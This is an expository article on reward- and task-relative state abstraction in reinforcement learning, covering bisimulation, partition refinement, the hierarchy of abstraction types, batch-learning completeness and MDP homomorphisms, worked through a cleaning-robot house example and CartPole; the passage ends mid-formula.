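# Reward- and task-relative state abstraction in reinforcement learning

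## States, rewards and what it means to simplify a problem

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn, by trial and feedback, to gather as much reward as possible. In all but the smallest problems, an agent faces too many situations to learn about each one separately, so it has to treat some of them as the same. A rule for doing this is called a state abstraction. The central question is whether the right rule depends on the agent's goal, or whether some ways of grouping situations are right for any goal.

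*The value of abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the need for such rules with a hiker who is west of a river at sunset and whose camp lies to the east. The hiker thinks in large chunks (this side of the river, the crossing, the camp) and ignores the colour of particular trees. Planning every footstep would be infeasible, because the work of learning about an environment and the work of computing a plan both grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A situation described by three yes-or-no facts has eight possible states, while one described by twenty has more than a million. In another example, the hiker takes up fishing and notices that some stretches of the bank have more vegetation than others, which helps predict where the fish are. The same vegetation was irrelevant to the walk back to camp, so which details the hiker can ignore depends on the goal.

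### The decision problem

To make the question precise one needs a formal model of a problem, with the goal as a separate part that can vary on its own. The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, the possible configurations of the world;
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
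- a reward function $R$, which attaches a number to what happens at each step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) adds a sixth part, the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. This constrains how we describe states. If a robot's last three positions affect what happens next, the state has to include them.

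Reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but the simplest form, $R(s)$, which depends only on the current state, is enough here. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Michael Littman proposed the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Abel assumes the hypothesis but adds that it deserves a more thorough philosophical treatment. Under this hypothesis, one can test whether the right abstraction depends on the goal by changing $R$ while keeping the states, actions and probabilities fixed.

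A policy $\pi$ is a rule for behaviour. For each state it gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of choosing each action, and a deterministic policy simply names one action per state. An agent that follows a policy receives a stream of rewards $r_t, r_{t+1}, r_{t+2}$ and so on. The return is the discounted sum of that stream:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the discount factor $\gamma$ serves two purposes. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours rewards that come sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and about 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Murphy also interprets $1 - \gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. At $\gamma = 0.9$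 that probability is one in ten, so the interaction lasts roughly ten steps on average. If no reward exceeds 1, the return at that discount cannot exceed $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$.

The value of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. In words, the value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted average value of whichever state comes next. In symbols:

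$$V^\pi(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

For the best possible behaviour, the average over the policy's actions gives way to a maximum:

$$V^*(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s')$$

There is one such equation for each state, and together they have exactly one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action that attains the maximum. Each action also has a value, $Q^*(s, a)$, which is the expected return from taking $a$ in state $s$ and behaving optimally afterwards.

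Value iteration is a standard way to find $V^*$. It starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly recomputes each state's value from the right-hand side of the equation until the values converge. Each pass updates every state, so an agent that can use fewer states does less computation per pass.

### Merging states

A state abstraction is a function $\phi: S \to S_\phi$ that maps each state of the original problem to an abstract state. States that map to the same abstract state form a class, and the agent no longer tells them apart.

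Abel's example is a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. The hallway is a grid, and the agent can move up, down, left or right. Its sideways position doesn't affect how soon it gets out, so $\phi$ can keep only the distance along the hall. This reduces a hall 10 squares wide and 50 long from 500 states to 50. But this saving depends on the reward. If the reward were in a square against the left-hand wall, the same $\phi$ would merge that square with squares from which the agent should step left.

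Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call one abstraction finer than another, and the second coarser, if the second merges every pair of states that the first merges. The finest abstraction merges no states, so it loses no information but simplifies nothing. The coarsest merges all of them, so the agent must follow the same rule in every state. Eight states can be grouped into classes in 4,140 ways, and sixteen states in more than ten billion. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that a representation with too much information slows learning, while one with too little keeps the agent from ever reaching the best policy.

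### When a plan for the small problem works in the large one

To plan with classes, the agent needs rewards and transition probabilities for classes. Abel builds them by averaging. Each state $s$ in a class $c$ gets a weight $w(s)$, the weights within a class add up to 1, and then

$$R_\phi(c) = \sum_{s \in c} w(s)\, R(s), \qquad T_\phi(c' \mid c, a) = \sum_{s \in c} w(s) \sum_{s' \in c'} T(s' \mid s, a)$$

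The result is an abstract MDP. The weights might reflect, for example, how often the agent visits each state, but the definition does not fix them, so a single $\phi$ yields many different abstract MDPs.

Averaging can go badly wrong, as a five-state example from Vereecken and colleagues shows. From state 1, action *a* leads to state 2a and action *b* leads to state 2b. Taking *a* next leads from 2a to state 3 with a reward of 0, and from 2b to state 4 with a reward of 1. If 2a and 2b are merged, the result of taking *a* in the merged state depends on how the agent got there, and an MDP rules out that kind of dependence on history. Weighting the two states equally gives each outcome a probability of one half and an expected reward of one half, and these figures are wrong for both original states.

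A good policy can exist at the level of classes even if an agent that plans with class averages cannot find it. Suppose nothing else in this example gives a reward. The best plan is then *b* followed by *a*. An agent that cannot tell 2a from 2b could still carry out that plan, since it never needs to act differently in the two states. But it would not find the plan by solving the abstract MDP, where both actions in state 1 lead to the same merged state and so look equally good.

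Carrying a plan back to the large problem is the easy part. The agent looks up the class of its current state and takes the action that the abstract policy $\pi_\phi$ prescribes for that class, so that $\pi(s) = \pi_\phi(\phi(s))$. The test of the abstraction is the value loss,

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

with both values computed in the original MDP. The small problem's own figures do not count, because a plan can look splendid there and do poorly in the world. Abel points out that the existence of a good policy over classes is necessary for an agent to learn good behaviour with $\phi$, though it is not sufficient. The five-state example bears this out.

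The loss over states can be summarized by its average or its worst case. Abel considers the average over starting states. *Windowed A-K-MDP* (2026), which looks for the best abstraction with at most $K$ abstract states, uses the worst state instead, because an average could hide a large loss in a rare but critical state. For example, if an agent starts in an emergency once in a thousand runs and loses 5 units of value there because of its abstraction, that loss adds only 0.005 to the average. For problems with real emergencies, the worst case seems the better measure.

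One safe approach is to merge only states that match in every respect that matters. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), an abstraction is exact when merged states have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each class, a condition closely related to bisimulation in the older literature. The choice of weights then makes no difference, because the numbers being averaged are equal. However, exact matches may be scarce. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) observe that exact abstractions don't simplify the problem in environments where no two situations are quite alike. They instead use approximate abstractions, which merge similar states and accept a limited loss.

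The exact condition and the value loss both depend on the reward. So we can't tell whether a given merger is harmless without specifying a reward, or a set of rewards under which it must be harmless.

### The house example

A cleaning robot works in a house with two rooms, a dish and a vase. A state records whether the robot is in the hall or the kitchen, whether the dish is dirty or clean, and whether the vase is whole or broken. That makes eight states, such as (hall, dirty, whole). The robot has three actions.

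| Action | What it does |
|---|---|
| Wash | In the kitchen, the dish becomes clean. In the hall, nothing changes. |
| Walk | The robot changes room with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is. |
| Rush | The robot changes room for certain, and the vase breaks if it was whole. |

A clean dish stays clean and a broken vase stays broken. At each step, the robot receives a reward based on the state it is in before its action takes effect. The discount factor is 0.9.

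We consider two rewards. The dish reward is 1 for each step the dish is clean and 0 otherwise. The vase reward is 1 for each step the vase is whole and 0 otherwise. The two problems are otherwise identical, with the same rooms, actions and probabilities.

Under the dish reward, the Bellman equation for the state (hall, dirty, whole) is

$$V^*(\text{hall, dirty, whole}) = 0 + 0.9 \max \begin{cases} V^*(\text{hall, dirty, whole}) & \text{(wash)} \\ 0.8\, V^*(\text{kitchen, dirty, whole}) + 0.2\, V^*(\text{hall, dirty, whole}) & \text{(walk)} \\ V^*(\text{kitchen, dirty, broken}) & \text{(rush)} \end{cases}$$

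Under the vase reward, the 0 in front becomes a 1. The rest of the equation looks the same, but $V^*$ has different values, and a different action may attain the maximum.

Several maps shrink the house's state space. A map that drops the vase and keeps the room and the dish leaves four classes of two states each, and so does a map that drops only the dish. A map that keeps only the vase leaves two classes of four. Which of these maps keeps enough information for a robot depends on its reward, and perhaps also on rewards it may receive later.

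Researchers disagree about what information an agent should keep, or will keep, when it simplifies a problem. One view is that it should keep only what its own reward needs, so a robot with the dish reward and a robot with the vase reward may rightly group the states of the same house differently. Another is that it should keep what any reward may need, because a representation based on how the world works, rather than on a particular reward, remains useful when the reward changes. A third view, the natural abstractions hypothesis, is a prediction that capable learners will converge on much the same summaries of the world whatever reward they pursue.

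## Merging states that behave alike under a reward: bisimulation

The strictest reward-relative rule is to merge states only if they have the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group of states. A grouping that follows this rule is called a bisimulation. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that washes dishes in a kitchen. New wallpaper doesn't affect the task, so a bisimulation can ignore it and track only where the dishes are and how dirty they are.

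The idea is older than reinforcement learning. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell described a version of it in 1960 for Markov chains, which are random processes without actions or rewards. A chain is "lumpable" if its states can be grouped so that all the states in a group have the same probability of moving to any given other group. One can then track the group without knowing the exact state. Suppose the cleaning robot in the house example only walks. It changes room with probability 0.8 whatever the condition of the dish and the vase, so the chain of eight states lumps into a chain of two states, one for each room.

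The word "bisimulation" comes from the theory of concurrent processes, the study of programs that run side by side. In this theory, two processes are equivalent if each can match any step the other takes and keep doing so afterwards. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou extended bisimulation to probabilistic processes in 1989. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, then applied it to MDPs and noted its relation to lumpability. Later papers usually take their definition from a longer treatment by Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig (2003).

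### The two conditions and why they preserve value

An abstraction $\phi$ is a bisimulation if, whenever $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$, the following holds for every action $a$ and every class $c$:

$$R(s_1, a) = R(s_2, a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in c} T(s' \mid s_1, a) = \sum_{s' \in c} T(s' \mid s_2, a)$$

In the house, the reward depends only on the state, so the first condition reduces to $R(s_1) = R(s_2)$. The second condition requires only that merged states have the same total probability of landing in each class, so they can lead to different individual states.

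These conditions guarantee that merged states have equal value under any policy that is itself defined on the classes. To see why, compute the policy's values by repeated passes, starting from zero everywhere. At the start, merged states trivially agree. Suppose they still agree after $k$ passes, so that each class $c$ has a single value $V_k(c)$. The next pass gives

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \phi(s)) \Big[ R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_c V_k(c) \sum_{s' \in c} T(s' \mid s, a) \Big]$$

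Every term on the right is the same for two merged states, so their values also agree after $k+1$ passes, and therefore in the limit. Replacing the average over actions with a maximum proves the same for the optimal values $V^*$. The abstract MDP satisfies the same equations, so its values equal those of the original MDP, and a plan that is optimal in the abstract MDP has zero value loss in the original.

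The guarantee does not cover policies that treat merged states differently. For example, a robot might wash a dirty dish only if the vase is whole and otherwise walk back and forth forever. Under the dish reward, when the robot is in the kitchen with a dirty dish, this policy is worth 9 if the vase is whole and 0 if it is broken, even though the vase doesn't affect the dish. This isn't a defect in the abstraction, because an agent that can't tell the two states apart can't follow such a policy.

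### Partition refinement

The definition looks circular, because the second condition refers to the classes that it is supposed to help us find. It also has many solutions, among them the finest abstraction, which merges nothing. The useful solution is the coarsest one, and Dean and Givan's algorithm finds it by starting too coarse and splitting:

1. Put states in the same class if they have the same rewards.
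2. Look for a class whose members have different probabilities of reaching some class under some action.
3. Split that class so that the members of each part agree, and return to step 2.
4. Stop when no such class remains.

Dean and Givan's algorithm never needs to undo a split. If two states have different chances of reaching a class, then however that class is later split, they will have different chances of reaching at least one of its pieces, because equal chances for every piece would add up to equal chances for the whole. So the two states can't share a class in any bisimulation that refines the current partition. The algorithm therefore always ends at the unique coarsest bisimulation, whatever the order of the splits. The number of splits grows in proportion to the number of classes in the result, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of classes.

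For the dish reward, step 1 produces two classes of four states, clean and dirty. The clean class needs no splitting, since a clean dish stays clean whatever the robot does. The dirty class fails the check on the wash action, which leads to the clean class with probability 1 from the kitchen and 0 from the hall. Splitting it by room gives three classes:

| Class under the dish reward | Number of states | Best action | Value |
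|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | Any | 10 |
| Dirty, robot in the kitchen | 2 | Wash | 9 |
| Dirty, robot in the hall | 2 | Rush | 8.1 |

Another round of checks produces no more splits, because the vase never affects the robot's movements or the dish. A clean dish gives a reward of 1 per step forever, for the maximum return of 10. In the kitchen, the robot is one step away from a clean dish, so the value is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. In the hall, the value is $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ if the robot rushes, but only about 7.94 if it walks, because walking sometimes fails.

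For the vase reward, step 1 separates the four states with a whole vase from the four with a broken one, and the algorithm stops there. From any state with a whole vase, washing and walking keep the vase whole, but rushing breaks it, regardless of the room and the dish. States with a whole vase are worth 10, and states with a broken one are worth 0.

The two runs differ only in the split in step 1, but neither final partition refines the other, so each robot needs a distinction that the other can ignore. The dish partition merges (hall, clean, whole) with (hall, clean, broken), which the vase partition keeps apart. The vase partition merges (hall, dirty, whole) with (kitchen, clean, whole), which the dish partition keeps apart.

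The dish run also shows that a state description may need facts that don't directly affect the reward. The dish reward depends only on the dish, but the description must also include the room because it determines whether washing works. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for states made up of several variables. Under their assumptions about how the variables influence one another, it is enough to keep the variables that directly affect the reward and all their causal ancestors, meaning the variables that affect those, and so on back. In their example, CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward, but predicting the return also requires both velocities.

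Keeping or dropping whole variables is less flexible than partition refinement, however. In the house, it yields four classes for the dish reward, one for each combination of room and dish. Refinement yields three because it can ignore the room when the dish is clean and track it when the dish is dirty. Dean and Givan give a similar example with eight states, described by three yes-or-no variables A, B and C, and a reward that depends only on A. The algorithm merges all the states in which A is true, separates the rest by B, and drops C.

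### The price of exactness

A problem may need a great many classes, and describing them can be hard, so finding them can take a long time even though the running time is modest as a function of their number. Large problems are usually given as a list of variables with rules for how each one changes, because a table of all the states would be too long to write out. Even-Dar and Mansour note that the algorithm of Givan and colleagues finds the smallest equivalent model when the table is available, but that the task is NP-hard when the problem is given as variables, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Dean and Givan show that a procedure that needs less computation but splits states into more classes than necessary still leads to optimal plans, as long as it makes at least the splits that the exact one would make, with a larger model as the only drawback.

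Requiring exact equality also means that a small difference in probabilities can split a class. Suppose that fragments of a broken vase get in the robot's way, so that walking succeeds with probability 0.79 instead of 0.8 once the vase is broken. Both dirty classes now fail the check on the walk action and split in two, giving five classes instead of three. An optimal robot doesn't need the two extra classes, because the best plan under the dish reward never involves walking. The plan is still to rush to the kitchen and wash, and the values are still 10, 9 and 8.1. A lot of later work on bisimulation replaces equality with a measure of distance between states. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) describes bisimulation as an exact answer that classical theory provides in special cases.

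A different response is to keep exact equality but demand it of less.

### Looser groupings

Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman organised the alternatives in a 2006 paper, *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. They defined five types of abstraction by what merged states must have in common, and proved that each type includes the one before it. Abel sets out the five definitions, which look like this when applied to the original house:

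| Merged states must share | Fewest classes, dish reward | Fewest classes, vase reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of reaching each class (bisimulation) | 3 | 2 |
| The value of every action under every policy on the classes | 3 | 2 |
| The optimal value $Q^*$ of every action | 3 | 2 |
| The best action and its value | 3 | 2 |
| The best action only | 2 | 1 |

The house is too simple to separate the first four rows, but small changes to it do. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.9 now and nothing later, and another gives nothing now and 1 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, both have a value of 0.9 whatever the agent does, so a grouping by action values can merge them, but bisimulation cannot, because their immediate rewards differ. Or suppose one corridor leads to a room where every action gives a reward of 1, and another leads to a room where only one action does.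 The corridors are equally good for an agent that acts optimally, so they have the same $Q^*$ values. The stricter types keep them apart because a policy that doesn't always choose the rewarded action would do worse in the second corridor.

When the broken vase hinders walking, the value of walking depends on the vase, so preserving every $Q^*$ value takes five classes. Preserving only the best action and its value takes three, because walking is never the best action.

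According to Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, an optimal plan in the abstract MDP is also optimal in the original one for every type of abstraction except the loosest. This is because, if merged states share the best action and its value, averaging their rewards and transitions leaves that value unchanged. Averaging also cannot raise another action's value above it, because no action has a higher value in any of the merged states.

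Q-learning estimates action values from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the current class and action towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next class. Walsh and colleagues report that with any of the three strictest types of abstraction, the estimates converge to values that yield an optimal policy. When merged states share only the best action and its value, the estimates may never converge. The values of inferior actions can differ between merged states, so the estimates for those actions depend on which states the agent visits, and this changes as its behaviour changes. The policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value is still optimal.

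Both guarantees fail for the loosest type. Under the dish reward, when the dish is dirty, washing is the only best action in the kitchen and rushing is the only best action in the hall. Once the dish is clean, all actions are equally good, so the clean states can join either group. One resulting abstraction keeps only the room, and the rule "wash in the kitchen, rush in the hall" is optimal in all eight states. But if the abstract MDP weights all states equally, each room has an average reward of 0.5, and washing appears to achieve nothing because it leads from the kitchen back to the kitchen. Every plan is then worth 5, so planning in the abstract MDP can't single out the optimal rule.

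Unequal weights can make the problem worse. Suppose the dish is clean in 80% of the robot's visits to the hall and 50% of its visits to the kitchen, perhaps because the robot tends to wait in the hall when it has finished. The abstract MDP then gives the hall a higher reward than the kitchen, 0.8 compared with 0.5. Its optimal plan is to go to the hall and stay there by choosing wash, which does nothing in that room. If the dish is dirty, a robot that follows this plan never cleans it and earns 0, when it could have earned 8.1 or 9.

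Q-learning has a related problem. Once the dish is clean, every action in either room brings a reward of 1. If the robot keeps trying all of them, all its Q-value estimates approach 10, so they don't favour washing when the next dirty dish appears.

The vase reward is the extreme case. A robot that always chooses wash never breaks the vase, so one class is enough to express an optimal policy. But in the one-state abstract MDP, all three actions have the same value. If a planner breaks the tie in favour of rushing, its policy has a value of 1 instead of 10 when the vase starts whole.

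Abel lists merging by best action as having zero value loss, which is correct in the sense that the best policy can still be expressed. Walsh and colleagues also note that methods that search directly over policies may still work. With two classes and three actions, there are only nine deterministic policies, and a robot could try each one in the real house.

Their test problem shows how much looser types can shrink the state space. An agent moves on a grid, and its state also includes a colour and a counter, each with $d$ possible values. One action advances the counter at a fixed cost, and another advances the colour at a cost that depends on the current colour. Preserving every $Q^*$ value requires the location and the colour, since the colour affects what the second action costs. Preserving the best action and its value requires only the location, because changing the colour is never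 worthwhile. For $d = 10$, the first abstraction reduces the 100 combinations of colour and counter at each location to 10, and the second reduces them to 1. Merging by best action alone also drops one of the two grid coordinates, but planning on what remains gives a suboptimal policy.

On this evidence, the best compromise seems to be the type that keeps the best action and its value, which Walsh and colleagues identify as giving the smallest models that still guarantee optimal planning. But grouping states by optimal value requires knowing those values, which the agent was trying to work out. Walsh and colleagues accept this requirement because they want to reuse the grouping in later problems. Bisimulation needs only the rewards and transition probabilities, so an agent that knows these can simplify a problem before solving it.

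### Completeness and learning from fixed data

A separate argument for the strict version comes from batch learning, in which an agent has to learn from a fixed set of recorded steps and can't gather more. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a standard method called fitted Q-iteration. It starts with a guess $f$ at the action values and computes, for each recorded step, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state according to $f$. It then looks for the function that best fits these targets within a fixed set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidates, and repeats the process with that function as the new guess. With unlimited data, the exact target would be

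$$(\mathcal{T} f)(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a) \max_{a'} f(s', a')$$

The known guarantees for the method assume completeness, which means that $\mathcal{T} f$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}$ for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$, so the method can represent the result of every update. This condition is stronger than realizability, which requires only that $\mathcal{F}$ contain the right answer, $Q^*$. Chen and Jiang show that, given completeness and data that cover the situations any policy might reach, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded steps.

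Given a state abstraction, a natural set of candidates is all functions that give merged states equal values. Chen and Jiang prove that this set is complete exactly when the abstraction is a bisimulation. The argument about passes shows that a bisimulation makes the set complete. Two kinds of test function are enough to prove the converse. If $f$ is zero everywhere, $\mathcal{T} f$ is just the reward, so merged states must have equal rewards for the set to be complete. If $f$ is 1 on a single class and 0 elsewhere, $\mathcal{T} f$ is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the probability of reaching that class, so those probabilities must match as well.

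Realizability corresponds to a looser type in the same hierarchy, since the set contains $Q^*$ exactly when merged states share all their $Q^*$ values. Adding functions to $\mathcal{F}$ cannot destroy realizability, but Chen and Jiang point out that it can destroy completeness. In the house, for example, moving (hall, clean, whole) into its own class makes the three-class partition for the dish reward finer, but the partition is no longer a bisimulation. The robot can walk into the new class from (kitchen, clean, whole) but not from (kitchen, clean, broken), and these two states are still merged.

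How much this adds to the case for bisimulation depends on what the agent needs. Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability alone is too weak for efficient batch learning with general sets of value functions, but noted that even a proof would leave room for conditions other than completeness. For groupings of states in particular, they cite results showing that planning with a model estimated from data finds an optimal policy even when merged states share only their $Q^*$ values, provided that every state and action appears often enough. So an agent that only needs the best policy for its reward can merge states under a weaker condition than bisimulation.

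With a bisimulation and enough data, each round of fitted Q-iteration gives exactly the update that the full problem would give, whatever mixture of merged states the data contain. With a looser grouping, the intermediate results depend on that mixture, and only the final result is reliable. Bisimulation also gives correct values for suboptimal policies defined on the classes, which is useful for comparing policies and not just finding the best one.

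All of this holds for one reward at a time, because the reward is part of $\mathcal{T}$. If the robot with the three dish classes receives the vase reward instead, completeness fails at the first update. The exact target computed from the zero function is 1 when the vase is whole and 0 when it is broken, and each of the three classes contains states of both kinds.

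## Merging states that differ only by relabelled actions: MDP homomorphisms

Bisimulation compares states action by action, so pushing left in one state has to match pushing left in the other. It therefore can't merge mirror-image states, where left in one does what right does in the other. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate the problem with a grid of 25 squares and a goal in the north-east corner. Folding the grid along the diagonal through that corner pairs squares that are equally far from the goal, and going east from one is as good as going north from the other. Dean and Givan's algorithm merges none of these pairs, because "east" has different effects in the two squares. If actions can be relabelled from square to square, merging the pairs reduces the 25 states to 15.

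### A map for states and a map for actions

A map that merges states in this way is an MDP homomorphism. Ravindran and Barto adapted the idea from the theory of finite automata, where a homomorphism is a map to a simpler machine that preserves how the machine moves from state to state. Their version has two parts. The first is a state abstraction $\phi$, as before. The second is an action map $\alpha_s$ for each state $s$, which gives every action available in $s$ a label in the abstract MDP. The two maps form a homomorphism if, for every state $s$, action $a$ and class $c$,

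$$R_\phi(\phi(s), \alpha_s(a)) = R(s, a), \qquad T_\phi(c \mid \phi(s), \alpha_s(a)) = \sum_{s' \in c} T(s' \mid s, a)$$

Every abstract action must also correspond to at least one real action in each state of the class. If $\alpha_s$ leaves all action names unchanged, these are the two conditions for a bisimulation.

The action map can let a homomorphism use fewer classes than bisimulation. Suppose that when the cleaning robot breaks the vase, two of its wires cross, so that from then on the walk command makes it rush and the rush command makes it walk. Under the dish reward, bisimulation now needs five classes instead of three, as it did when fragments of the vase hindered walking. A homomorphism still needs only three, because it relabels "walk" and "rush" as "unreliable move" and "reliable move", and swaps the two labels when the vase breaks.

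The action map can also merge actions within a state. Once the dish is clean, all three commands give the same reward and keep the robot in the clean class, so one abstract action can stand for all of them. The house has 24 state-action pairs, and the abstract MDP has seven.

### Carrying the solution back

Ravindran and Barto prove that a homomorphism preserves optimal values:

$$Q^*(s, a) = Q^*_\phi(\phi(s), \alpha_s(a))$$

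The proof is the same as for bisimulation, except that it compares matched actions instead of actions with the same name. Relabelling the actions in a state doesn't change the maximum over them.

To use an abstract policy $\pi_\phi$ in the real problem, the agent has to translate its labels back into actions. Ravindran and Barto call this lifting. If several real actions share a label, they split its probability equally:

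$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_\phi(\alpha_s(a) \mid \phi(s))}{\text{number of actions in } s \text{ with the label } \alpha_s(a)}$$

In the miswired house, the best abstract action in a dirty hall is the reliable move. The lifted policy issues the rush command if the vase is whole and the walk command if it is broken. When the dish is clean, the policy gives each of the three commands a probability of one third. Any other split would work just as well, because actions that share a label are equally good. Ravindran and Barto prove that lifting an optimal abstract policy always gives an optimal policy in the original MDP.

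Partition refinement can find the smallest such model if it splits groups of state-action pairs rather than groups of states. Ravindran and Barto warn that this may take as long as solving the original problem.

### The cart-pole reflection

The standard example of a symmetry comes from the pole-balancing task CartPole, where the two actions are to push the cart left or right. van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, use its mirror symmetry, which reverses the sign of all four state variables and swaps the two actions. Here is one state with its reflection:

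| | State $s$ | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 0.5 m right | 0.5 m left |
| Pole angle | 3° right | 3° left |
| Cart velocity | 0.2 m/s right | 0.2 m/s left |
| Pole's angular velocity | 1°/s right | 1°/s left |
| Label for "push right" | Towards the tilt | Away from the tilt |
| Label for "push left" | Away from the tilt | Towards the tilt |

The reflection gives a homomorphism in four steps:

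1. Check the reward. The agent earns 1 per step until the pole falls too far or the cart leaves the track, and the limits are the same on both sides. So the two states earn the same.
2. Check the dynamics. If pushing right in $s$ leads to $s'$, then pushing left in the mirror image leads to the mirror image of $s'$.
3. Merge each state with its reflection, and label the actions by their direction relative to the tilt. (If the pole is exactly upright, another variable can decide which side counts as which.)
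4. Solve the smaller problem and lift the answer. If the abstract policy pushes towards the tilt with probability 0.9, the lifted policy pushes right with probability 0.9 in $s$ and left with probability 0.9 in its mirror image.

Not every homomorphism comes from a symmetry, which must be a reversible mapping of the problem onto itself. Under the dish reward, the robot can ignore whether the vase is broken. But no symmetry swaps whole and broken vases, because a whole vase can break while a broken one stays broken.

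### A symmetry of the world can fail for a reward

Suppose the designer of the cart-pole task adds a bonus of 0.1 for each step that the cart spends left of centre. The physics is still symmetrical, but step 1 now fails because a state with the cart on the left earns 1.1 and its mirror image earns 1. The agent can no longer merge the two states. A bonus for staying near the centre would still allow the merge, because mirror-image states would earn the same bonus.

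Ravindran and Barto's 25-square grid also shows that the goal's position determines which states symmetry can merge. Without a goal, a square grid has eight symmetries: four reflections and four rotations, counting the identity (rotation by zero degrees). If the goal is in the central square, all eight remain and the squares fall into six classes. If it is in a corner, only one reflection and the identity remain, which gives 15 classes. If it is on the edge next to a corner, only the identity remains, so symmetry merges nothing. Which squares merge also depends on which corner contains the goal. With the goal in the north-east corner, the north-west and south-east corners merge. With the goal in the south-east corner, the agent has to tell them apart.

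The same dependence appears when an agent gathers information instead of reward. In *Geometric Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (De Santi, Arangath Joseph and colleagues, 2024), an agent moves around to measure pollution from a single source. Places at the same distance from the source have the same pollution level, so the agent can learn about all of them from one measurement. The classes depend on what the agent is measuring, so a different quantity in the same area could require different classes.

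### Building symmetry into networks

A neural network can benefit from a homomorphism without an explicit list of classes. Van der Pol and colleagues restrict the network so that mirroring a state always mirrors the action probabilities, a property called equivariance. What the network learns from a pole falling right then applies immediately to a pole falling left.

They get this by restricting each layer. Let $L_g$ be the matrix that transforms a layer's input under symmetry $g$, and $K_g$ the matrix that transforms its output. The weights $W$ must satisfy $K_g W = W L_g$ for every $g$. Averaging turns any weights into suitable ones:

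$$\frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} K_g^{-1} W L_g$$

Here $G$ is the set of symmetries and $|G|$ is their number. A single layer that turns the four cart-pole variables into a score for each action has eight weights and two constants. The reflection forces the weights for "left" to be the negatives of those for "right", and the two constants to be equal, so training has to find five numbers instead of ten.

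In experiments on CartPole, a predator-prey grid world, and the video game Pong, van der Pol and colleagues found that equivariant networks learned faster than ordinary ones with a similar number of trainable parameters. On Pong, the equivariant networks also outperformed networks trained on mirrored copies of the data. The paper reports learning curves but no single figure for the speed-up. The Pong runs cover only the first 15 million frames, when 50 to 200 million is typical, so they are evidence of faster early learning more than of better final play. The advantage was much smaller on another game, Breakout.

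A designer has to supply the symmetry for such a network. In *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Zhao and colleagues (2022) instead let the agent learn the two maps while it learns its policy, using a soft measure of how well state-action pairs match. Their method is for continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. It is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. They prove that, for an exact homomorphism, this direction is the same in the abstract MDP as in the original, so the agent can use both estimates to update one policy. With a learned map, the abstract estimate may vary less from sample to sample, but with some bias.

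The 2022 proof covers only deterministic policies and one-to-one action maps. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, 2023) extends it to stochastic policies and to maps that merge actions. Both papers report better performance than strong existing methods on simulated control tasks in which the agent sees only images. The later paper finds that stochastic policies do better than deterministic ones when the symmetry is continuous, such as rotation by any angle.

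### How much experience a symmetry saves

Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, published in September 2026, work out the savings for problems with episodes of fixed length $H$. They count the episodes in which the agent's policy falls more than $\epsilon$ short of the best expected reward. A known result says that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, a suitable algorithm keeps this number below a bound of order

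$$\frac{H^2\, C\, |S|\, |A|}{\epsilon^2} \ln \frac{1}{\delta}$$

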